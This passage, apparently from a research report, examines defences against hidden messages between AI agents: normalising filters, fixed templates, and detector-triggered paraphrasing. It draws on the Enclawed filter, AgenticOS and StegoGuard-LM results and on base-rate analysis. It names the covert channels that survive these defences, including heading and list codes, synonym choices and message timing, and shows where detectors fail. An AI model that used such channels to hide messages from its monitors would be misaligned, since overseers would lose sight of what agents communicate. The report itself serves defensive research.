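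| What the sender can vary | Bits available | Rule that removes the choice |
|---|---:|---|
| Kind of space, from 4 options, at 200 places | 400 | Use the ordinary space |
| One space or two at 14 sentence gaps | 14 | Use one space |
| Case of 4 headings | 4 | Print headings in capitals |
| Marker for each of 12 bullets | 19 | Use hyphens |
| Order of 5 data fields | 6.9 | Sort by name |
| Bold or plain type for 8 key terms | 8 | Remove bold |
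| Order of 4 interchangeable sections | 4.6 | No general rule |

The report could hold about 457 hidden bits before filtering and 4.6 afterwards. Nearly nine tenths of the original capacity came from the choice of space character, which is one of the easiest choices to remove. The last few bits are much harder to remove, and 28 such filtered reports could still carry a 128-bit encryption key.

### A working filter and its results

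Metere built several of these rules into one program. Everything an agent writes to the outside passes through a single checkpoint, though the same arrangement could stand between two agents. The program has ten defences, most of which act on the message in a fixed order:

1. A normalising stage deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and sorts JSON fields.
2. Scanners look for passwords, random-looking data and repeated messages.
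3. Lossy stages shorten runs of spaces and punctuation and standardise some word choices. A language model can rephrase the whole message instead of the fixed rules for words.
4. The last stages control when and how often messages go out.

Each stage can pass a message on, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. The program also keeps an allowance of suspicious bits for each destination. For example, it deducts 6n bits for n characters of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, because each character can hold up to 6 bits. The allowance refills at a steady rate, and when it runs out, the program delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The allowance limits only leaks that the scanner can estimate. A code in the headings would probably use none of it, because it doesn't make the text look random.

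A filter that blocked everything unusual from the first day would damage legitimate code and tables. Metere therefore turns on the normalising stage immediately, while the lossy stages only log what they would have done. The operator can turn on the lossy stages after seeing how they would affect normal traffic.

To measure what gets through, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in harmless messages and matching programs that try to recover them after filtering. The remaining capacity is the mutual information between each bit sent, X, and the bit recovered, Y:

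I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂(p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))).

Here p(x,y) is how often the sender hides x and the receiver recovers y, and p(x) × p(y) is how often this would happen if x and y were unrelated. In that case, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is zero. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often and the receiver gets every bit right, the mutual information is one bit.

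Unlike the percentage of correct answers, this measure also counts a signal that the receiver reads backwards. For example, the 38% score for the "employment" and "job" code corresponds to about 0.04 bits if the errors were equally common in both directions.

In a small sample, a channel that carries no information can appear to carry a little. A receiver that guesses might get 48% of the bits right, and a formula based only on accuracy would count this as about a thousandth of a bit. Metere instead calculates the mutual information directly, subtracts a standard correction for chance patterns (about 0.72/N bits for a sample of N bits), and counts negative results as zero.

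| Where the message was | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with every stage on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invisible characters (three kinds) | 100% | 100% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% |
| Order of JSON fields | 100% | 100% |
| Number of spaces | 0% | 100% |
| Number of punctuation marks | 0% | 100% |
| Choice of synonyms | 0% | 100% |
| Blocks of base64 | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | not applied | 100% |

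By default, the program flagged every message that contained one of the four codes it let through, but the payload still arrived intact. An operator who reads the log a day later will learn of the leak too late to stop it. Metere also gives no results for clean text, so the 100% detection rate is little evidence that the program can tell coded messages from clean ones, since a scanner that flagged every message would achieve the same rate.

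The result for spaces is surprising because one of Metere's examples shows the normalising stage removing extra spaces. If it did so reliably, that channel would have been closed by default. The measured result is probably more reliable than the example.

Timing was the hardest channel to close. Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. The filter removed the channel only when it released messages at a constant rate, which makes users wait longer for replies.

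Metere also tested normalisation on wording, running 40 trials for each of four codes based on synonyms, contractions and active or passive sentences. Replacing every variant with a standard one reduced all four to zero. Normalisation can therefore work on a wording channel, but only for the words and constructions on its list, and fixed substitutions will sometimes produce awkward phrases.

### How far the zeros can be trusted

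Each result in the main table comes from 20 trials. Such a small sample is less of a problem for a fixed rule than for a language model, because a rule that deletes a character in one text will normally delete it in the next. But if a programming error let one message in fifty through unchanged, 20 trials would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

A measured zero also shows only that one receiver failed. Suppose a filter removes the first hidden bit and leaves the rest. A receiver that mistakes the second bit for the first, the third for the second, and so on will do no better than guessing on a random message. A receiver that allowed for the shift could recover nearly all of the message. Comparing the normalising stage's outputs avoids this problem, because if every variant produces the same text, no receiver can tell the variants apart.

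Metere wrote both the codes and the filter, so the filter may already have been built to handle those codes. Metere's company, Enclawed, includes the filter in its software for running agents, so it has an interest in the result. The zeros could still be correct, and the argument from identical outputs supports several of them. Codes written by someone trying to beat the filter would be a more demanding test.

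The biggest gap in Metere's measurements is that none of the codes used capitals, list style, bold or other Markdown. The normalising stage doesn't appear to change these features, so the heading and list codes from the loan summaries would probably pass through the filter in its default state, and might pass even under full enforcement. The stage most likely to affect them is the language model that rephrases messages. Metere argues that this model discards the sender's words and structure completely, but left it out of the measurements because its output varies. The loan experiment gives good reason to doubt the claim, because its mild paraphraser preserved the heading code perfectly. The rephrasing stage also sends a message on unchanged if its model is unavailable.

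This gap looks easy to narrow. A stage that printed all headings and list markers in one style would be simpler than several that the program already has, and Metere designed the benchmark so that other people could add codes to it. Someone would also need to test whether filtering makes agents worse at ordinary work. Paraphrasing made ChatDev's agents much less successful, and Metere reports no comparable test of agents working through the filter.

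### Fixed templates

Another option is to limit the sender's choices before it writes anything. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for AI agents that works this way. An agent submits a structured request to a gateway, which checks the fields and carries the request out. The agent can't send raw data to the outside world. For sensitive work, the output must follow a fixed template or use fields with a set list of permitted values.

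In the loan office, the writing model might fill in a form with six fields, choosing one of four options for each, such as a range for the applicant's income or expenses. An ordinary program would then turn these choices into a summary. Because the program determines the headings, lists, spacing and wording, none of them could carry a payload. The form has 4,096 possible versions, so the whole summary could carry at most 12 bits, including the facts it was meant to convey. Normalisation can't set a limit like this, because it doesn't change the content.

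Much of that room would be hard to misuse. A monitor that can see the application could check the income range, and a program could fill in the field without the model. The risk is greater in fields that call for judgement. If the model had to rate an applicant's career prospects as good, fair or poor, it could still use the favourable and unfavourable readings that survived both paraphrasers in the loan experiment. A single free-text comment box would bring back all the other channels.

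Zhao and colleagues accept that some covert channels would remain. An agent could still vary the timing or length of its messages, decide whether to make a request, or choose among legitimate summaries, phrasings or orders. They suggest sending messages in fixed-size blocks at fixed times, and limiting how many an agent can send. *AgenticOS* describes a design and reports no measurements, so the capacity of the remaining channels is unknown.

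Templates also require someone to foresee what an agent will need to say. That is realistic for loan applications, where every case raises the same few questions, but much less so for an agent that has found an unfamiliar fault in a program and has to explain it to another agent.

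## When rewriting depends on a detector

Paraphrasing takes time and money and can damage a message, so an operator may want to paraphrase only the messages that look suspicious. Protection then depends on the detector as well as the paraphraser. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) measured how much of a good defence's protection remains when it runs only on the texts a detector flags.

### The same answers in four versions

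Dimgba and Williams had two small open models answer conversational and technical prompts, then made three more versions of each answer, each with a message hidden by a different method. They compared the defences on all four versions of the 104 answers where every method worked, so differences in topic can't explain why one method did better than another.

In the token-rank versions, software picks almost every token from the model's eight most likely candidates, and each pick encodes one bit. An answer of 67 tokens holds 67 bits, but the sender needs access to the model's probabilities. The synonym versions hold only one to four bits each, and 52 of the original 160 answers had no suitable word to swap. Both of these methods are wording channels. The third is a formatting channel, which inserts invisible Unicode characters that encode eight bits.

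The detector uses two other small language models to calculate how likely the words in an answer are, because hiding a message tends to make the wording less natural. It combines these likelihoods with a few other measures, such as whether the answer fits the prompt, into a single score. If the score passes a threshold, a model with two billion parameters rewords the answer. A separate scanner looks for invisible characters, and a fixed rule deletes any it finds.

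Dimgba and Williams tried two thresholds. The strict one aimed to flag 1% of clean answers, while the sensitive one balanced missed messages against false alarms. They also tested what happens without a detector, when the defence treats every answer. All the figures below are out of 104:

| Result | Every answer treated | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token-rank messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
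| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Unicode messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean answers rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

A message counts as stopped if the receiver can't recover all of it, so part of a stopped message could still get through. There was little sign of this in the token-rank channel, where the receiver decoded 946 bits after rewriting and got 469 right, about what guessing would give. Deleting invisible characters stopped every Unicode message but left all the token-rank and synonym messages intact.

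### Detection times rewriting

The share of hidden messages that such a defence stops is roughly

share stopped ≈ d × r,

where d is the share that the detector flags and r is the share that rewriting destroys. The formula is exact if flagged messages are as easy to destroy as the others.

For synonyms, r is 103/104, or 99%. The strict detector flagged one of the 104 messages, so d and the product are both about 1%, which corresponds to the one message in the table. The sensitive detector's published scores imply that it flagged 72 messages, so d is 69%. The formula predicts that rewriting would stop about 71 of them, and it stopped all 72.

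Improving the rewriter would barely help at the strict setting, because 103 of the 104 messages never reach it. A much worse rewriter that destroyed only half of the messages it received would stop 52 if it ran on everything.

The detector does badly on synonyms because so little of the text changes. In one published example, the coded answer differs from the clean one by a single word. A randomly chosen synonym message scored higher than a randomly chosen clean answer 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for token ranks was 99%, but that may be due more to the crude encoder than to the detector, since some of those texts had errors that a person would notice too, such as "schedulING". With a perfectly secure scheme like that of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, d would equal the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the operator could stop more messages only by rewriting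 more clean text.

A single average would hide these differences. The strict detector and the scanner together caught exactly half of the 312 hidden messages: every Unicode message, 51 token-rank messages and one synonym message.

The number of messages that got through also doesn't measure how much information leaked. At the strict setting, 103 synonym messages got through with at most four bits each, or at most 412 bits in total. Only 53 token-rank messages got through, but each carried at least 56 bits, or at least 2,968 in total. The token-rank channel therefore leaked at least seven times as much information as the synonym channel, even though detection failed most clearly on the synonym channel.

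In a smaller test over four rounds, a sender that could react to earlier failures got more bits through than one that couldn't. Dimgba and Williams caution that the gains were not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

### When hidden messages are rare

Three quarters of the texts in this test contained a payload. The share is probably tiny in ordinary traffic, so most alarms could be false even with a good detector.

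Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. But so do 1% of the healthy people, which is nearly 10,000. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who commit the fallacy overlook how rare the disease is and guess far too high.

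If p is the share of messages with a payload and f is the share of clean messages that the detector flags, then

share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a company's agents exchange a million messages a day, and 100 of them contain a synonym payload. With the rates that Dimgba and Williams measured, a day's results would be:

| Detector | Hidden messages flagged | Clean messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
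|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitive | 69 | about 336,500 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Strict | 1 | about 9,600 | 1 in 10,000 |

At the strict setting, the detector flagged one of 104 synonym messages and one of 104 clean answers, so a flagged message is no more likely to have a synonym payload than one picked at random. Both rates are uncertain. One false alarm in 104 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

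Very low false-alarm rates are hard to achieve. Axelsson considered a small computer network with about 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if a detector caught both, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only 2% of its alarms were real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such a system, even if they had time to check every alarm. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that detectors based on machine learning were only slightly better than those of 2000, and that most still flagged around one harmless event in a hundred.

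Lowering a detector's false-alarm rate usually means missing more hidden messages. *Leveraging Generative Models for Covert Messaging* (2021) considers a platform where 10 of 10,000 posts contain a hidden message. Its strongest detector, set to flag 0.1% of ordinary posts, would find two of those ten and wrongly flag ten ordinary posts.

### Two million pictures and no message

For example, after newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in online pictures, Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions and ran a detector for hidden messages on them. It flagged about 17,000.

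Most of the flags pointed to one hiding program, which protects its messages with a password. Provos and Honeyman used about 60 computers to try dictionary words as passwords on those images. They also planted test images with known passwords to check that the search worked. The search found those but no genuine messages. Strong passwords or other hiding programs could have defeated it, but Provos and Honeyman thought it most likely that hardly anyone was hiding messages this way.

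Their detector had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, but it flagged nearly 1% of the eBay images. Many of these were of lower quality than the camera's photographs, and drawings or plain backgrounds could also mislead the detector. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of material may therefore be far too low for another. Dimgba and Williams tested their detector on topics it hadn't seen in training, but all the texts were short answers to similar prompts. Its false-alarm rate on program code or error reports could be quite different.

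Provos and Honeyman could check a flagged image by trying to guess its password. A monitor who suspects a code in the choice of words or bullets may have no comparable test, since ordinary writing habits can produce similar patterns.

### What a false alarm costs

In the network Axelsson described, each alarm takes up someone's time. When a program rewrites flagged messages automatically, nobody has to investigate, so the harm from a false alarm is that a clean message gets changed.

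The sensitive detector is still somewhat useful by this measure. In the example with a million messages, it would cause about 4,900 unnecessary rewrites for each hidden message it stopped, compared with about 10,000 if the program rewrote everything. But it would miss three in ten hidden messages. The strict detector would also cause about 10,000 unnecessary rewrites for each hidden message it stopped, so rewriting 1% of messages at random would work just as well.

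The harm done by a rewrite is less clear. Dimgba and Williams used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, to compare clean answers before and after the defence. The average in the four-round test was 0.987, but two thirds of the answers had passed through unchanged. The rewritten ones averaged 0.96, and the lowest score was 0.92. The model that did the rewriting also supplied the measure, and nobody checked the facts in the rewritten answers. A rewrite can score high even when the content has changed. One published rewrite of advice for graduate students dropped the recommendation to balance academic work with personal life and added a reminder to take breaks. The original answer contained a payload, but the detector had also flagged the clean version.

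False alarms also add up over a long task. If each of n clean messages has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Even a low false-positive rate per message can cause trouble for a team like ChatDev's. At the strict detector's measured rate, a project with 100 clean messages would have a 62% chance of at least one unnecessary rewrite. At the sensitive setting, about 34 of the 100 messages would change.

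False alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that are about to leak information. At a threshold that flagged 5% of single actions, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag if errors were independent, but only 59% did. A stricter threshold, set per episode so that an operator could use it to halt an agent, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

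### Cheap checks first

Operators already check selectively for other kinds of misuse because checking everything thoroughly is expensive. An earlier version of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper arrangement in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. Together with other improvements, this made the checks 5.4 times cheaper than running a single large classifier on everything. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described how they screen traffic, and the common pattern is to run a cheap check on everything and a stronger one on whatever the first check flags.

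The small classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag only leads to another check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. A defence against hidden messages could use a similar arrangement to reduce unnecessary rewriting, but it can't catch a message that the first check misses. If the sensitive detector passed its flags to a better one that confirmed 90% of the real messages, the defence would stop 69% × 90% × 99%, or about 62%, of synonym messages, compared with 69% without the extra check. Catching nearly all of them would require a much lower threshold for the first check, and this detector would probably then flag most clean text too.

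### Rules that can run on every message

A fixed rule for formatting avoids most of this problem because it doesn't need a detector. For example, deleting invisible characters doesn't change a message that has none, so the operator can apply that rule to every message, which makes d equal to 1. For the features that the rule fully standardises, r is also 1, so the defence stops every payload in them, however rare payloads are. The scanner in *StegoGuard-LM* gave the same result because it found every Unicode payload and flagged no clean answers.

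Harmless quirks, such as o3's narrow no-break spaces, then cause little trouble. They would cause much more if they triggered a full rewrite or shut the agent down instead.

Computer security has a precedent for applying such rules to everything. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires government agencies to validate all data that passes through a content filter on systems classified Confidential or higher, and to block whatever fails. It also says that converting a file to another format can make malicious content harmless by "separating the presentation format from the data". The manual covers harmful files rather than hidden messages, but agencies don't have to decide which files look suspicious before applying the check.

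The case for always running a rule depends on what the rule changes. Deleting every invisible character can change words in Persian. Dimgba and Williams say that removal rules need tests on multilingual text and legitimate formatting. Standardising bullets or headings would alter many clean messages but seldom change their meaning, so an operator can accept frequent changes of this kind more easily than frequent paraphrasing.

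*StegoGuard-LM* did not test visible formatting such as lists and capitals. Its scanner checks only for invisible characters, and its detector relies mainly on how likely the words are, so nobody knows how often it would flag a code in headings or bullets. Detection might not help much anyway. If the rewriter treated headings as the mild paraphraser did in the loan experiment, r would be zero for the heading code, and rewriting would stop none of the coded messages even if the detector flagged them all.
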